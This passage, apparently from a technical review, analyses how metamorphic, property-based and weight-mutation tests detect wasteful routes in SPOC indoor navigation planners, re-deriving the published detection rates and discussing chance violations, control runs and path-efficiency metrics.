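In all of these comparisons, p is the share of starts from which an unchanged policy fails. A tester who randomly changes the policy's weights instead estimates the share of altered copies that do better on a given task. Neither share can be inferred from the other. A robot might crash in one flat in ten even though almost no random change to its network would prevent any of those crashes. Testing 300 altered copies might then reveal nothing, while testing the unchanged policy in 30 random flats would have a 96% chance of revealing a crash.

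## The three families compared on four indoor navigation planners

In December 2025, Wu and colleagues compared all three families on the same household planners. Their random methods change the planner's weights, not the starting states, so the comparison doesn't cover random testing in the usual sense. The comparison also includes two property rules, two metamorphic relations adapted from earlier work and four new metamorphic relations. The new relations and a filter that chooses among possible follow-up tests make up NoD-DGMT (non-optimal decisions and diversity-guided metamorphic testing).

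NoD-DGMT had the highest average detection rate, 31.9%, but one of the older metamorphic relations came within five percentage points of it. The filter accounts for most of that gap.

### The planners and their tasks

All the tests ran in AI2-THOR, a simulator of furnished houses. The four planners are versions of SPOC, a robot controller from Ehsani, Gupta and colleagues (2023). SPOC was trained to imitate a program that has access to the full layout of a house and follows the shortest path to the target. The training data covered about 200,000 computer-generated houses with one to eight rooms. SPOC itself receives only an instruction and images from two cameras, but it keeps a memory of earlier images and actions in the run. Although its training examples contained only shortest paths, it learned to look into rooms and turn back when it doesn't find the object.

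The robot has 20 possible actions. It can move 20 cm forward or back, turn by 6 or 30 degrees, move its arm and gripper, or end the run. Wu and colleagues use the number of steps as the cost, so a 6-degree turn counts as much as a 20 cm move. SPOC draws each action at random according to the probabilities its network assigns, so it may take a different route when it repeats a task.

Two of the planners, DINOv2 and SigLIP, are named after the pretrained networks that process their images. SigLIP-Nav uses the same image network as SigLIP but was trained on seven navigation tasks with more varied instructions, such as finding "the smallest vase in the bedroom". The simulator also gives SigLIP-Det the target's exact position in the image whenever the target is visible. A physical robot would need a separate object detector to find this position.

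In experiments by Ehsani and colleagues, the DINOv2 planner completed 47.5% of its object-finding tasks, SigLIP 55%, SigLIP-Nav 57.5% and SigLIP-Det 85%. Wu and colleagues took their source tasks from the same benchmark, which uses 15 types of object.

### Four changes that should not save steps

Each new relation changes the task or the run in a way that should not let an optimal planner finish in fewer steps.

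The detour relation applies the triangle inequality, so visiting another place on the way to the target should not save steps. The robot pursues a different object for a quarter of the number of steps in the source run, then switches back to the original target whether or not it has reached the other object. In one example, the robot first headed for a pillow and saw more of the house on the way. It then skipped a room that it had searched in the source run.

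For the replaced-action relation, the tester changes one action halfway through the source run and lets the planner continue from there. If the source run was optimal, no other action at that point can lead to a shorter run. In one house, replacing a left turn with a right turn saved more than 40 steps, because the robot no longer went into a corner of the room.

The third relation makes the finishing condition stricter. Any run that meets the stricter condition also meets the original one, so the shortest run cannot become shorter. Wu and colleagues apply this by narrowing the camera's field of view to as little as 75% of its original width. This makes the window for seeing the target smaller, but it also changes every image the planner uses to choose actions. In their example, the robot found a chair sooner with the narrower view, because with the normal view it missed the chair at first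 and kept exploring.

The last relation changes only the appearance of the scene. The tester gives surfaces new materials of a similar type, or alters the color and brightness of the lights. The walls, furniture and target don't move, so the shortest route stays the same. In one house, a robot looking for a bed took 149 steps in the original lighting and 44 in dimmer light. Wu and colleagues suggest that the bed stood out more in the dimmer scene.

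### Which pairs count as violations

For each relation and planner, Wu and colleagues prepared 200 source cases and 200 follow-up cases. Their procedure runs the planner on both cases in a pair and sets the pair aside if either run fails. Otherwise it reports a violation if the follow-up run took fewer steps, even by one.

The check counts only pairs in which the change helped the planner, so it ignores longer follow-up runs. When the changes are only cosmetic, the source route is still available, and a longer follow-up run would show that the planner wasted steps in the changed scene.

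Wu and colleagues also measure the share of steps saved:

severity = (source steps − follow-up steps) / source steps.

A saving of up to 10% is slight, one over 10% and up to 20% is moderate, and one over 20% is severe. The run that fell from 149 steps to 44 has a severity of about 70%.

Each published rate is based on fewer than 200 pairs. For example, SigLIP's violation rates in the detour tests were 14.3%, 25.6% and 36.4% for long, medium and short tasks. These fit 4 violations in 28 pairs, 10 in 39 and 16 in 44, which add up to 30 in 111, the overall rate of 27.0%. The same calculation gives 93 to 111 pairs per relation for each of the three weaker planners, and 163 to 168 for SigLIP-Det.

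Those numbers are close to the 95, 110, 115 and 170 source tasks, out of 200, that the planners would complete at the success rates above. Nearly every follow-up run may have succeeded when its source run did. Alternatively, the violation rates may count pairs with a failed follow-up as passes, which would make the rates somewhat too low. Either way, the violation rates apply only to tasks the planner can complete.

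The next table adds up the four planners' results, using counts worked out from the published percentages in this way.

| Relation | Pairs | Slight violations | Moderate violations | Severe violations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Detour | 471 | 30 | 30 | 109 |
| Replaced action | 475 | 50 | 25 | 24 |
| Stricter finishing condition | 476 | 37 | 37 | 102 |
| Cosmetic scene change | 466 | 60 | 27 | 85 |

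About half of the 616 violations were severe. Slight violations outnumbered moderate ones by 177 to 119, and they were the most common kind for the replaced-action relation. These counts only partly support Wu and colleagues' statement that severe violations were consistently the most common and slight ones the least. The severe class is also much wider than the others, because it covers every saving from 20% to almost 100%.

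The replaced-action relation leaves less room for severe violations because its follow-up run changes course only at the halfway point. If that run repeats the first half of the source run, it can save at most half of the steps.

The best relation also depends on the length of the task. The detour relation was violated in 46% of short tasks, 35% of medium ones and 21% of long ones. The replaced-action relation did much worse overall, but it was violated in 25% of long tasks, more than the detour relation.

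### What the diversity filter does

A tester can change the same source case in many ways, such as by sending the robot on different detours. The filter picks one candidate before the follow-up run. Its criterion depends on the relation:

- For a detour, it picks the intermediate point farthest from the original path.
- For a replaced action, GPT-4 picks the action whose meaning differs most from the planned one. For example, it might replace "move ahead" with "move back" rather than "rotate right".
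- For the finishing condition, it picks the largest change, which in these tests means the narrowest field of view on offer.
- For a cosmetic change, it picks the scene that looks least like the original.

The filter favors candidates that change the source case the most. Despite its name, it doesn't compare them with earlier tests to avoid repetition. Wu and colleagues measure diversity afterward by grouping the violations by the robot's initial view and action sequence and counting the distinct combinations. The filter raised the average count from 18.1 to 21.4. Part of that increase may come from the larger number of violations, since more cases can fall into more groups.

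The filter raised the detection rate in all 16 combinations of relation and planner, by an average of 4.3 percentage points. The individual gains are uncertain because the samples are small. For example, SigLIP's gain on the detour relation was 0.9 points, or about one pair out of 111. But increases in all 16 combinations would be unlikely if the filter had no effect.

### The six methods used for comparison

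Both older metamorphic methods come from tests of other systems. MT-Obstacle adds obstacles to the scene, which should not shorten the shortest run. MT-Transform adapts the relations that Zhang and colleagues designed for path-planning programs, and changes the points on the route, the hazards in the environment or the geometry of the map.

The property-based methods are the lenient version of the no-revisit rule, which allows two visits to a grid cell, and the sub-path rule, which restarts the robot partway along its own path.

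Both random methods create an altered copy of the planner and run it on the same task. One adds small random numbers drawn from a bell curve (Gaussian noise) to the network's weights. The other reverses the signals of some of the network's neurons. A violation occurs when the altered copy reaches the target in fewer steps than the original.

### Detection rates

The table gives the percentage of test cases in which each method reported a violation. The average weights the planners equally, although SigLIP-Det had far more valid pairs than the others.

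| Method | DINOv2 | SigLIP | SigLIP-Nav | SigLIP-Det | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Detour | 23.7 | 27.0 | 33.3 | 50.3 | 33.6 |
| Replaced action | 15.7 | 20.0 | 21.0 | 24.5 | 20.3 |
| Stricter finishing condition | 32.6 | 37.1 | 40.7 | 36.9 | 36.9 |
| Cosmetic scene change | 34.0 | 40.6 | 37.0 | 36.3 | 37.0 |
| **Four new relations, with filter** | 26.5 | 31.2 | 33.0 | 37.0 | 31.9 |
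| **Four new relations, no filter** | 21.8 | 27.6 | 28.9 | 32.2 | 27.6 |
| MT-Transform | 19.8 | 26.4 | 28.9 | 33.9 | 27.3 |
| MT-Obstacle | 14.1 | 17.5 | 25.2 | 24.3 | 20.3 |
| Sub-path rule | 8.6 | 12.0 | 14.3 | 13.8 | 12.2 |
| No-revisit rule | 3.3 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| Gaussian weight noise | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.8 | 2.2 |
| Neuron inversion | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |

The paper's introduction contrasts NoD-DGMT's 31.9% with 5.7% for "baselines". The 5.7% is the average for the two property rules and the two random methods, and excludes the two metamorphic baselines, which were the strongest. The average for all six baselines is 11.7%, and the best of them, MT-Transform, reached 27.3%.

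### How large the advantage is

NoD-DGMT's rate is a little under five percentage points higher than MT-Transform's, a relative increase of 16.8%. Most of this increase comes from the filter. Without it, the new relations average 27.6%, almost the same as MT-Transform's rate. They do slightly better than MT-Transform on DINOv2 and SigLIP, equally well on SigLIP-Nav and slightly worse on SigLIP-Det.

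Wu and colleagues attribute MT-Transform's lower rate partly to its lack of such a filter. A similar filter might help MT-Transform, since larger changes could expose more violations there too. The experiment therefore shows that the new relations with a filter beat MT-Transform without one, but not that the relations themselves are better on average.

The remaining difference of 0.3 points is far too small to matter. If MT-Transform had about 470 valid pairs, as each of the new relations did, the 95% margin of error on its rate would be about four points. Even the full advantage of NoD-DGMT is not much larger.

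Detection rates also varied widely among the four relations behind the average. Without the filter, cosmetic changes had a rate of 32.6% and the stricter finishing condition 31.5%, both above MT-Transform. The detour relation had a rate of 28.9%, and replaced actions only 17.5%, below both older metamorphic methods. A tester who had to choose one relation would do better with a cosmetic change than the average suggests.

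### Families and individual methods

The ranking by family depends on whether the sub-path rule, which compares two runs, counts as property-based or metamorphic. Wu and colleagues count it as property-based, so the two property-based rules average 8.7% and the two older metamorphic methods average 23.8%. If the sub-path rule counts as metamorphic instead, the older metamorphic methods average 19.9% and the no-revisit rule is the only property-based method left, at 5.1%.

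Every method that compares two runs of the unchanged planner did better than the no-revisit rule on all four planners. But the rates for these methods range from 12.2% for the sub-path rule to 37.0% for cosmetic changes, so choosing a good relation matters at least as much as choosing metamorphic testing. The evidence against property-based testing is narrow, because the no-revisit rule is only one of many rules a tester could apply to a single run.

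The random methods found no violations in five of their eight combinations with a planner. Gaussian noise had a rate of 1.1% on DINOv2, which would be a single case out of about 90. SigLIP-Det was the exception, with neuron inversion reporting violations in 12.7% of its test cases, nearly as many as the sub-path rule and almost twice as many as the no-revisit rule. The low averages for weight changes therefore combine three planners with almost no violations and one with a substantial number.

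### A higher rate does not mean a worse planner

With the filter, the average rate for the new relations ranges from 26.5% on DINOv2 to 37.0% on SigLIP-Det. Wu and colleagues suggest that DINOv2's rate is low because it generalizes better and behaves more consistently when the scene changes. They attribute SigLIP-Det's high rate to its exact information about the target, which may make it more sensitive to changes in the goal or scene.

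But a planner can behave consistently and still be inefficient. Ehsani and colleagues scored each successful run by how close it came to the shortest possible length, and gave failed runs zero. Dividing the planners' average scores by their success rates gives an average efficiency of about 69% for DINOv2, 77% for SigLIP and 72% for SigLIP-Det on the tasks each planner completed. DINOv2 had the lowest violation rate of the three but was also the least efficient. It may waste steps in much the same way before and after a change, in which case comparing the two runs would not expose the waste.

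The planners also completed different sets of tasks. SigLIP-Det found the object in many houses where the others failed, and some of those houses may be harder to search efficiently. A fairer comparison would use only the tasks that all four planners completed.

### Later work

The 31.9% figure still comes only from this one set of experiments. In their 2026 survey of 93 studies on metamorphic testing and language models, Zheng and colleagues describe NoD-DGMT as extending metamorphic testing from whether an agent completes its task to how efficiently it does so. They cite it only as a preprint and mention no replication.

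The most closely related robot studies, by Xu and colleagues and Valle and colleagues, don't measure wasted steps, but the robot-arm results support the idea that irrelevant details of a scene can strongly affect a robot. At the strictest threshold, adding an irrelevant object produced the highest violation rate in 18 of 20 model-task combinations. Lighting changes had a more moderate effect at the middle threshold, so it would be useful to split the 37.0% for cosmetic changes into lighting and materials.

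### Comparing the methods per simulator run

The detection rates are not adjusted for the number of runs each test case needs, which is two for a metamorphic case and one for a no-revisit check. The following table roughly corrects for this, assuming that the sub-path rule uses one restart per task, the random methods use one altered copy per task, and the tester makes a new source run for every case.

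| Method | Runs per case | Violations per 100 cases | Violations per 100 runs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Four new relations, with filter | 2 | 31.9 | 16 |
| MT-Transform | 2 | 27.3 | 14 |
| MT-Obstacle | 2 | 20.3 | 10 |
| Sub-path rule | 2 | 12.2 | 6 |
| No-revisit rule | 1 | 5.1 | 5 |
| Neuron inversion | 2 | 3.2 | 2 |
| Gaussian weight noise | 2 | 2.2 | 1 |

The new relations yield about six times as many violations per case as the no-revisit rule, but only about three times as many per run. The sub-path rule loses most of its advantage over the no-revisit rule when violations are counted per run. This count slightly understates the sub-path rule's efficiency, because a restarted run covers only part of the route and takes less time than a full run.

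Metamorphic relations can share a source run. Applying all four new relations to 100 tasks that the planner can complete would therefore take 500 runs instead of 800. At the average rates, this would produce about 128 reports, or 26 per 100 runs. One wasteful source run can violate several relations, so some of the reports would concern the same run. Four reports about one run may help a developer understand what went wrong, but they add less than reports about four separate tasks.

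Valle and colleagues shared source runs among their five relations, so they needed 11,184 runs instead of 18,640. Average run time ranged from 7.5 to 35 seconds, depending on the model. The whole experiment took about 61 hours of GPU time and would have taken about 101 hours without sharing.

Failed runs also add to the testing time. Wu and colleagues' procedure runs both cases in a pair before checking whether either failed. A tester could run the source case first and skip the follow-up if the planner doesn't find the object. At DINOv2's success rate, this would avoid about 105 of the 400 runs for each relation. It would avoid far fewer for SigLIP-Det, which fails only 15% of its tasks.

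The filter needs no extra runs of the planner, but it has to compare candidate scenes and prompt GPT-4 to choose among actions, and a count of runs leaves out this work. The added work is probably small next to a household search of several hundred steps, but only a comparison with a fixed time limit, like the 12-hour experiments by Kang and colleagues, would show whether it is.

But the tester can use both the no-revisit rule and the metamorphic relations. The rule uses only the robot's recorded positions, so it can check every source and follow-up run that the other methods have already produced, without further simulation. That makes even a detection rate of 5.1% useful, especially if the rule flags some runs that the metamorphic relations missed.

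## What a reported violation shows about the planner

In the household experiments, a violation of one of the new relations means the follow-up run took fewer steps than the source run. Wu and colleagues treat each violation as evidence of a non-optimal decision. That could mean that a shorter path exists, that the planner chose badly given what it had seen, or that the tester's change caused the difference. Two step counts can prove only the first of these claims, and each of the others needs its own evidence.

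### When the shorter path is real

A shorter follow-up run proves that the source run was wasteful if its actions would also have completed the original task in the original scene. Detours and replaced actions meet this condition because both runs take place in the same house. New materials and lights don't affect which moves are possible. A target visible through a narrower camera view is also visible through the normal one. A path around added obstacles is also open in the original scene, which doesn't have them.

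Testers need to take more care when they change the map. They have to mirror back a route through a mirrored house, and a route through a shrunken house may be too short for the original.

Noise can also cause the same actions to take the robot to different places in the two scenes. The Allen Institute for AI's *RoboTHOR API Reference*, which covers part of the AI2-THOR simulator, lists settings that add random errors to each movement and rotation. Wu and colleagues don't mention using such noise.

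A tester can check a reported violation by replaying the follow-up run's actions in the original scene, without the neural network. If the robot reaches the target, the source run was non-optimal by definition, whatever made the two runs differ. But the definition is so broad that it covers a run with even one wasted turn and almost any search in an unfamiliar house.

### A good search can violate a relation

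Suppose a robot stands in a corridor between two rooms. A mug is in the left room with probability 0.6 and in the right room with probability 0.4. Each room is 10 steps away, in opposite directions, and the robot can't see into a room until it gets there.

If the robot searches the left room first, it needs 10 steps when the mug is there and 30 when it isn't (10 to the left room and 20 to the other one). The expected cost is

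0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 30 = 18.

Searching the room on the right first has an expected cost of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 30 = 22, so the best policy is to start on the left.

If the mug is on the right, the source run takes 30 steps. In the detour relation, the robot first heads for another object for a quarter as many steps, or about 7. If this takes it to the right, the right room is then 3 steps away and is the best place to look first. The robot finds the mug after 10 steps in total, and the tester records a severe violation. If the mug is on the left, the source run takes 10 steps, and no detour can make the run shorter. A robot that searches optimally therefore violates the relation in 40% of cases when the detour is to the right.

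A worse planner can violate the relation less often than a better one. If a robot always searches the right room first, a detour to the right takes it where it was already going. Both of its runs take 10 steps when the mug is on the right and 30 when it is on the left. It never violates the relation, although it needs four more steps on average than the optimal robot.

The length of the detour also depends on the result of the source run. The robot gets a 7-step detour only after a 30-step source run, in which it has looked in the wrong room. To find out whether starting to the right is a better search rule, the tester would have to fix that rule in advance and try it in every house. A robot that always begins with 7 steps to the right finds the mug in 10 steps or 30, with an average of 22. It takes fewer steps than the original planner in 40% of houses, but more on average.

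This kind of uncertainty is part of object search, which *ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) defines as finding an object in an "unexplored environment". In Wu and colleagues' pillow example, the detour helped by showing the robot more of the house. The source run, which lacked that information, may still have been a reasonable search.

### Bad choices that the planner could have avoided

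A tester can use the simulator to find when the target first enters the camera's view, and divide each run at that point. Extra steps are harder to justify after the first sighting than before it, when they may be part of a sensible search. In the two-room example, all 20 extra steps come before the robot can see the mug.

The robot that found a bed sooner in dimmer light is a different case. Wu and colleagues report that in normal light it entered the bedroom but did not notice the bed. If the recorded images show the bed, the robot had the information it needed but failed to recognize the object. Ehsani and colleagues identify the same kind of fault as the main cause of SPOC's failed tasks.

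Training can also produce a poor search strategy, because the expert program that SPOC imitated knows where everything is. In the two-room house, this expert would go left in 60% of the training examples and right in 40%. A robot that can't see the mug might learn to copy those proportions. Its expected cost would be

0.6 × 18 + 0.4 × 22 = 19.6,

compared with 18 for always starting on the left. Ehsani and colleagues cite a proof that imitating an expert with extra information must lead to worse behavior in some settings, a problem known as the imitation gap. The robot that copies the expert's proportions really does choose badly given what it knows. But a single pair of runs can't show this, because the optimal robot also takes 30 steps whenever the mug is on the right.

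### How often chance makes the second run shorter

The imitating robot can also produce violations when the tester changes nothing. Suppose it does the same task twice. Whether the mug is on the left or the right, the robot has a 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% chance of going to the wrong room on the first run and the correct room on the second, which makes the second run shorter.

Such variation could have several sources in SPOC planners. SPOC draws its actions at random, although the formula that Wu and colleagues give for a planner takes the most likely action at each step. Each action is also an input for the next step, so one unusual action can change the rest of the run.

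SPOC's camera images also vary at random, because Ehsani and colleagues alter them during testing as well as training. They always change the colors, blur the image and crop it, and they sometimes adjust the sharpness. Even a version of SPOC that always took the most likely action could therefore follow different routes on two runs of the same task. The robot may also already see the house in slightly different colors each time, which resembles the effect of the lighting changes in the cosmetic relation.

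The chance rate of violations follows from a simple symmetry. Let S be the cost of the source run and F the cost of the follow-up run. The two costs are exchangeable if swapping them would leave all the probabilities the same, as with two independent runs of the same planner on the same task. In that case,

P(F < S) = P(S < F).

The only other possibility is a tie, so

P(F < S) = (1 − P(tie)) / 2.

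If 26% of pairs tie and the rest split evenly, the follow-up run is shorter in 37% of pairs, which matches the average violation rate for cosmetic changes. The same calculation gives each planner's published rate if the tie rate is 32% for DINOv2, 19% for SigLIP, 26% for SigLIP-Nav and 27% for SigLIP-Det. Wu and colleagues don't report the number of ties or any repeated runs of unchanged tasks, so their figures don't show how much of the 37% is due to the new materials and lights.

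Under exchangeability, the expected violation rate can't exceed 50%, but on short tasks SigLIP-Det violated the detour relation in 67.2% of pairs, which is consistent with 41 out of 61. If each pair had a 50% chance of a violation, the chance of 41 or more would be less than 1%. This rate was the highest among 48 combinations of planner, relation and task length, so some of the excess may be luck. Still, a detour would normally add steps, so the result suggests that detours often helped this planner, perhaps by showing it more of the house.

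Running several follow-up tests on one source run makes chance violations more common. Suppose the tester makes k follow-up runs, none of the changes has any effect, and there are no ties. Each of the k + 1 runs is equally likely to be the shortest, so at least one follow-up run beats the source run with probability

k / (k + 1).

Four ineffective changes would thus flag 80% of source runs. Each flagged run would be non-optimal, because the tester has found a shorter path, but the changes would not have helped find that path.

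Fixing the random seed removes ordinary variation between runs of the same task. However, a slightly dimmer light could still change one early decision and send the robot along another route. The lighting would then have caused the difference in that pair of runs, but across many houses the new route might be longer as often as it was shorter. As with seed-bugs, which run looks better can still be a matter of luck.

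### Control runs

The most direct control is to run each task twice without changing anything and count how often the second run is shorter. If this happens in 30% of pairs, and in 37% when the second run has a cosmetic change, the change accounts for at most about seven of those 37 percentage points.

As a control, a tester can also carry out the steps of each change without altering the task. For the detour relation, the planner could receive a new instruction that names the same target. For the replaced-action relation, the tester could replace an action with itself. Wu and colleagues scaled the camera's field of view by factors from 0.75 to 1.0, and a factor of 1.0 would be the control. For cosmetic changes, the tester could reload the house with its original materials and lights. These controls would also reveal side effects of the testing software, such as a planner losing its memory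 when the instruction changes.

Wan and colleagues describe Provael, a robot-testing tool that reports how often an attack drives a robot into an unsafe region and how often the same check is triggered without an attack. On the one policy tested so far, the check was triggered without an attack in two of 50 runs.

Detecting a small effect takes many control runs. A tester would need about 700 pairs in each group to have an 80% chance of telling a rate of 37% from a control rate of 30% at the usual 5% significance level. If the control rate were 27%, about 340 pairs in each group would be enough. Using the same tasks in both groups could reduce these numbers. The published percentages imply about 470 pairs per relation for all four planners together.

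NoD-DGMT's algorithm returns the costs of both runs, so Wu and colleagues may already have the data to count the follow-up runs that took longer, too. Their percentages fit about 172 violations in 466 cosmetic pairs. If another 172 follow-up runs were longer and 122 pairs tied, the results would not suggest that the changes tended to shorten runs. If only 100 were longer, the imbalance would be unlikely to be due to chance.

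However, this count can't replace repeated runs. Random changes in lighting might strongly affect individual runs while making them longer as often as shorter. Repeated runs would reveal that effect if, for example, 80% of the unchanged pairs tied but only 26% of the changed ones did. The count also doesn't suit the detour relation, because a detour should normally make the run longer.

### Failed runs and unclear denominators

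If the change has no effect, leaving out every pair with a failed run doesn't affect the chance calculation, because this rule treats both runs equally. But it also excludes some of the most serious effects a change can have, such as new lighting making the robot miss the bed completely.

It is also unclear which total the published percentages refer to. Wu and colleagues define the detection rate as a share of all executed test cases, of which each relation had 400, yet the percentages fit totals of only 93 to 168 pairs. The choice affects comparisons between planners, as the detour relation shows:

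| Planner | Violations | Share of inferred pairs | Share of 200 tasks | Share of 400 test cases |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SigLIP | 30 | 27.0% of 111 | 15.0% | 7.5% |
| SigLIP-Det | 83 | 50.3% of 165 | 41.5% | 20.8% |

SigLIP-Det's rate is 1.9 times SigLIP's when calculated from pairs and 2.8 times when calculated from tasks. Both figures are valid, but the share of pairs describes only successful runs, while the share of tasks also depends on how often the planner succeeds.

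If the experiments counted pairs with a failed follow-up run as passes, the chance rate would be lower too. If 26% of successful pairs tied and 10% of follow-up runs failed, it would fall from 37% to about 33%. Publishing the number of source failures, follow-up failures, ties, longer runs and shorter runs would remove the ambiguity.

### Shortest paths as ground truth

Finding the best plan is often infeasible, but navigation in a simulated house is an easier case. The simulator has a complete map, so a program can calculate the shortest path to the target. Navigation benchmarks have used such paths for years. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, proposed a score called success weighted by path length, or SPL:

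SPL = (1/N) × Σ Sᵢ × ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ).

Here N is the number of tasks, Sᵢ is 1 if the robot completes task i and 0 if it fails, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest path and pᵢ is the distance the robot traveled. A robot scores 0.5 if it completes every task but travels twice as far as necessary, or if it takes the shortest path in half its tasks and fails the rest. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) still describes SPL as a key metric.

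SPL measures distance, so it is a poor check on tests that count steps. Batra and colleagues note that it doesn't penalize turning on the spot, and *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) adds that it ignores pauses. In *Selective Visual Representations Improve Convergence and Generalization for Embodied AI* (2023), one agent completed tasks in fewer steps than another but received a lower SPL. The paper therefore introduced success weighted by episode length (SEL), which replaces SPL's two distances with step counts. An expert program with full information about the house supplies the reference count.

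Ehsani and colleagues used SEL to evaluate SPOC. Wu and colleagues also had the step counts of reference paths, which they used to sort tasks into short, medium and long. They could have used the same counts to check whether every source run was optimal. If the reference path takes 40 steps and the robot takes 60, the robot's run is not optimal, and no follow-up run is needed to show this.

A run that matches the reference may still be longer than necessary. SPOC's expert follows the shortest path only approximately, because the robot moves and turns by fixed amounts. To confirm that a run was optimal, the tester would need an exact search over the robot's positions and headings, or a lower bound on its length that the run meets.

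A shortest path also says little about whether the planner chose badly, since the program that calculates it knows where the target is. In the two-room example, the best possible searcher has an average SPL of

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (10/30) = 0.73.

A score below 1 therefore does not prove that the search was bad. Anderson and colleagues expected 0.5 to be a good score in reasonably complex, unfamiliar environments and suggested measuring people's scores to set a more reliable standard.

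Another possible standard is a program that also has to search for the target. Ehsani and colleagues built one that searches the house room by room, approaching unseen objects until it has seen at least 75% of those in the room. As soon as the target comes into view, the program heads for it. This is a fairer comparison than the shortest path, but the program still has information about the house that SPOC lacks.

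### Recall and false alarms

With reference paths, a tester can measure how well each method detects waste. Recall is the share of wasteful source runs that a method flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of efficient source runs that it flags. A detection rate combines these two with the share of runs that are wasteful.

For a method with no false alarms,

detection rate = recall × share of runs that are wasteful.

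For SigLIP, the four new relations had an average detection rate of 31.2%, and average efficiency on completed tasks (the reference number of steps divided by the robot's) was about 77%. If every wasteful run had an efficiency of 50%, about 47% of the runs would be wasteful and the relations would have an average recall of about two-thirds. If that efficiency were 75% instead, about 93% would be wasteful and the average recall would be about one-third. Both cases fit the published averages, but the reference step count for each task could distinguish them.

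Whether a report is a false alarm depends on which claim the tester wants to check. If the tester has replayed a shorter path in the original scene, that shows the planner's path was longer than necessary. The no-revisit rule doesn't produce a better run, so its reports can't be confirmed this way. The reports behind its average rate of 5.1% might all be correct, or many might be mistaken.

The detour relation can also produce false alarms when a tester uses it to find bad choices. In the two-room example, every violation by the optimal robot would be a false alarm. Wan and colleagues recommend reporting false positives and false negatives separately, with the number of labeled cases behind each. For planners, testers should also state whether a label means that a shorter path existed or that the robot should have chosen it.

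The labels also need a threshold, since a single extra step is rarely worth fixing. Testers could measure recall separately at thresholds of 10%, 20% and 50% above the reference. Comparing a run with the reference would also measure severity better than comparing it with the follow-up run. The robot that took 149 steps in its first run and 44 in the follow-up wasted at least 105 steps, but if the reference path took only 30, the robot wasted at least 119.

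In a simulator, good reference paths can show that a run was wasteful, so metamorphic tests are hardly needed for that. Measuring the tests' performance there is mainly useful for learning which relations to trust on physical robots and other systems without reference paths.

### Comparing average performance

A tester has to compare averages to show that a planner searches badly or that a change usually affects it. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) presents N-SCORE, a method for comparing two robot policies on any score between 0 and 1. The tester doesn't have to fix the number of runs in advance. For navigation, the score could be the reference number of steps divided by the actual number, capped at 1. A failed run would score 0, so the tester would have no reason to drop it.

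Let r₀ be the original policy's score on a trial and r₁ the new policy's score. N-SCORE keeps a running measure of evidence, X, which starts at 1. After trial n, it becomes

Xₙ = Xₙ₋₁ × (1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)),

where ξ is a number from 0 to 1 that the method chooses before it sees the new scores. The tester concludes that the new policy is better once X reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable risk of a false positive. For a 5% risk, the threshold is 20.

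Suppose ξ is 0.5 and the new policy scores 0.9 while the original scores 0.5. X is then multiplied by 1.2, so 17 such results in a row would take it past 20. If the scores are swapped, X is multiplied by 0.8. One result of each kind leaves X at 0.96 times its starting value.

If the new policy is no better on average, the expected value of X never grows, and the probability that X ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The tester can therefore check X after every trial and stop as soon as it reaches 20. Checking an ordinary significance test after every trial can raise its false-positive rate above the stated level.

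Comparing policies can take far fewer runs when the scores are detailed. Snyder and colleagues compared robot policies on five simulated manipulation tasks, with a limit of 2,000 runs. The N-SCORE method needed 598 runs when it used scores for partial progress, while the best method that used only success or failure needed 1,280. A count of violations also leaves out detail, namely how many steps each follow-up run saved.

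For the detour relation, r₀ could come from the unchanged planner and r₁ from the planner with a detour rule chosen in advance. In the two-room example, the average scores would be 0.73 for the optimal searcher and 0.60 for the rule that starts to the right, so N-SCORE would rarely classify the detour as an improvement. If a detour rule that used only information available to the robot scored higher on average across many houses, the planner would have been searching badly. The same method could compare a planner's scores in normal and dimmed light, with one test in each direction if the tester doesn't know which should be higher.

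The guarantee requires independent trials. A hundred runs in each of five houses can be weaker evidence than one run in each of 500, because a robot may have the same difficulty every time it enters a particular house. A comparison of averages also doesn't identify which runs were wasteful, so a developer looking for a specific fault still needs the individual violations and their replayed paths.

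## Why random changes to a planner's weights reveal few violations

Both random methods in the household comparison run an altered copy of the planner on the same task and look for a shorter path. Any path the copy finds is also open to the original planner, so the tester doesn't have to argue that a changed task is no easier than the original one.

This is a form of differential testing, in which a tester runs two systems on the same input and treats a disagreement, or a better result, as evidence of a fault. Violation rates averaged only 2.2% for weight noise and 3.2% for neuron inversion, and neither method found any violations on SigLIP or SigLIP-Nav. Wu and colleagues say this is because random changes to weights don't target planning inefficiencies. But random changes to lighting or materials don't target them either, and those produced violations in 32.6% of pairs even without the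 diversity filter. The low rates also result from how random weight changes affect a network.

### Operators built to make faulty networks

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMutation*, introduced both kinds of alteration as a way to grade test data. They start with tests that a network passes, create mutants of the network, and run the same tests on each mutant. For a network that sorts inputs into classes, a test "kills" a class of a mutant if the original put the input in that class and the mutant does not. The score of a set of tests is

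mutation score = killed classes, added up over all mutants / (mutants × classes).

If a set of tests kills four of ten classes in one mutant and six in another, its score is 10/20, or 0.5. A higher score suggests that the tests are better at detecting faults. This scheme does not account for mutants that perform better than the original.

Gaussian fuzzing is DeepMutation's name for the weight noise. Neuron activation inversion flips the sign of a neuron's input just before the activation function, which turns that input into the neuron's output. If the activation function replaces negative values with zero, a neuron with an input of 2 now outputs 0 instead of 2, and a neuron with an input of −2 outputs 2 instead of 0. Inversion therefore changes each affected neuron drastically. The DeepMutation software alters 1% of a model's neurons by default, according to *Provably Lossless Acceleration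 of DNN Mutation Testing via Memoization* (2026).

A useful mutant performs only slightly worse than the original. Ma and colleagues discard mutants with very high error rates, and *Using Fourier Analysis and Mutant Clustering to Accelerate DNN Mutation Testing* (2025) avoids operators that alter whole layers because they tend to produce trivial mutants. Wu and colleagues don't mention a similar check on their altered planners.

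Random alterations rarely improve small control policies either. Of the 240 mutants that Li and colleagues used to test their trained thresholds, only nine completed at least as many tasks as the original policy. Some mutants had altered layers, so the comparison with weight noise is rough.

### What a shorter run requires

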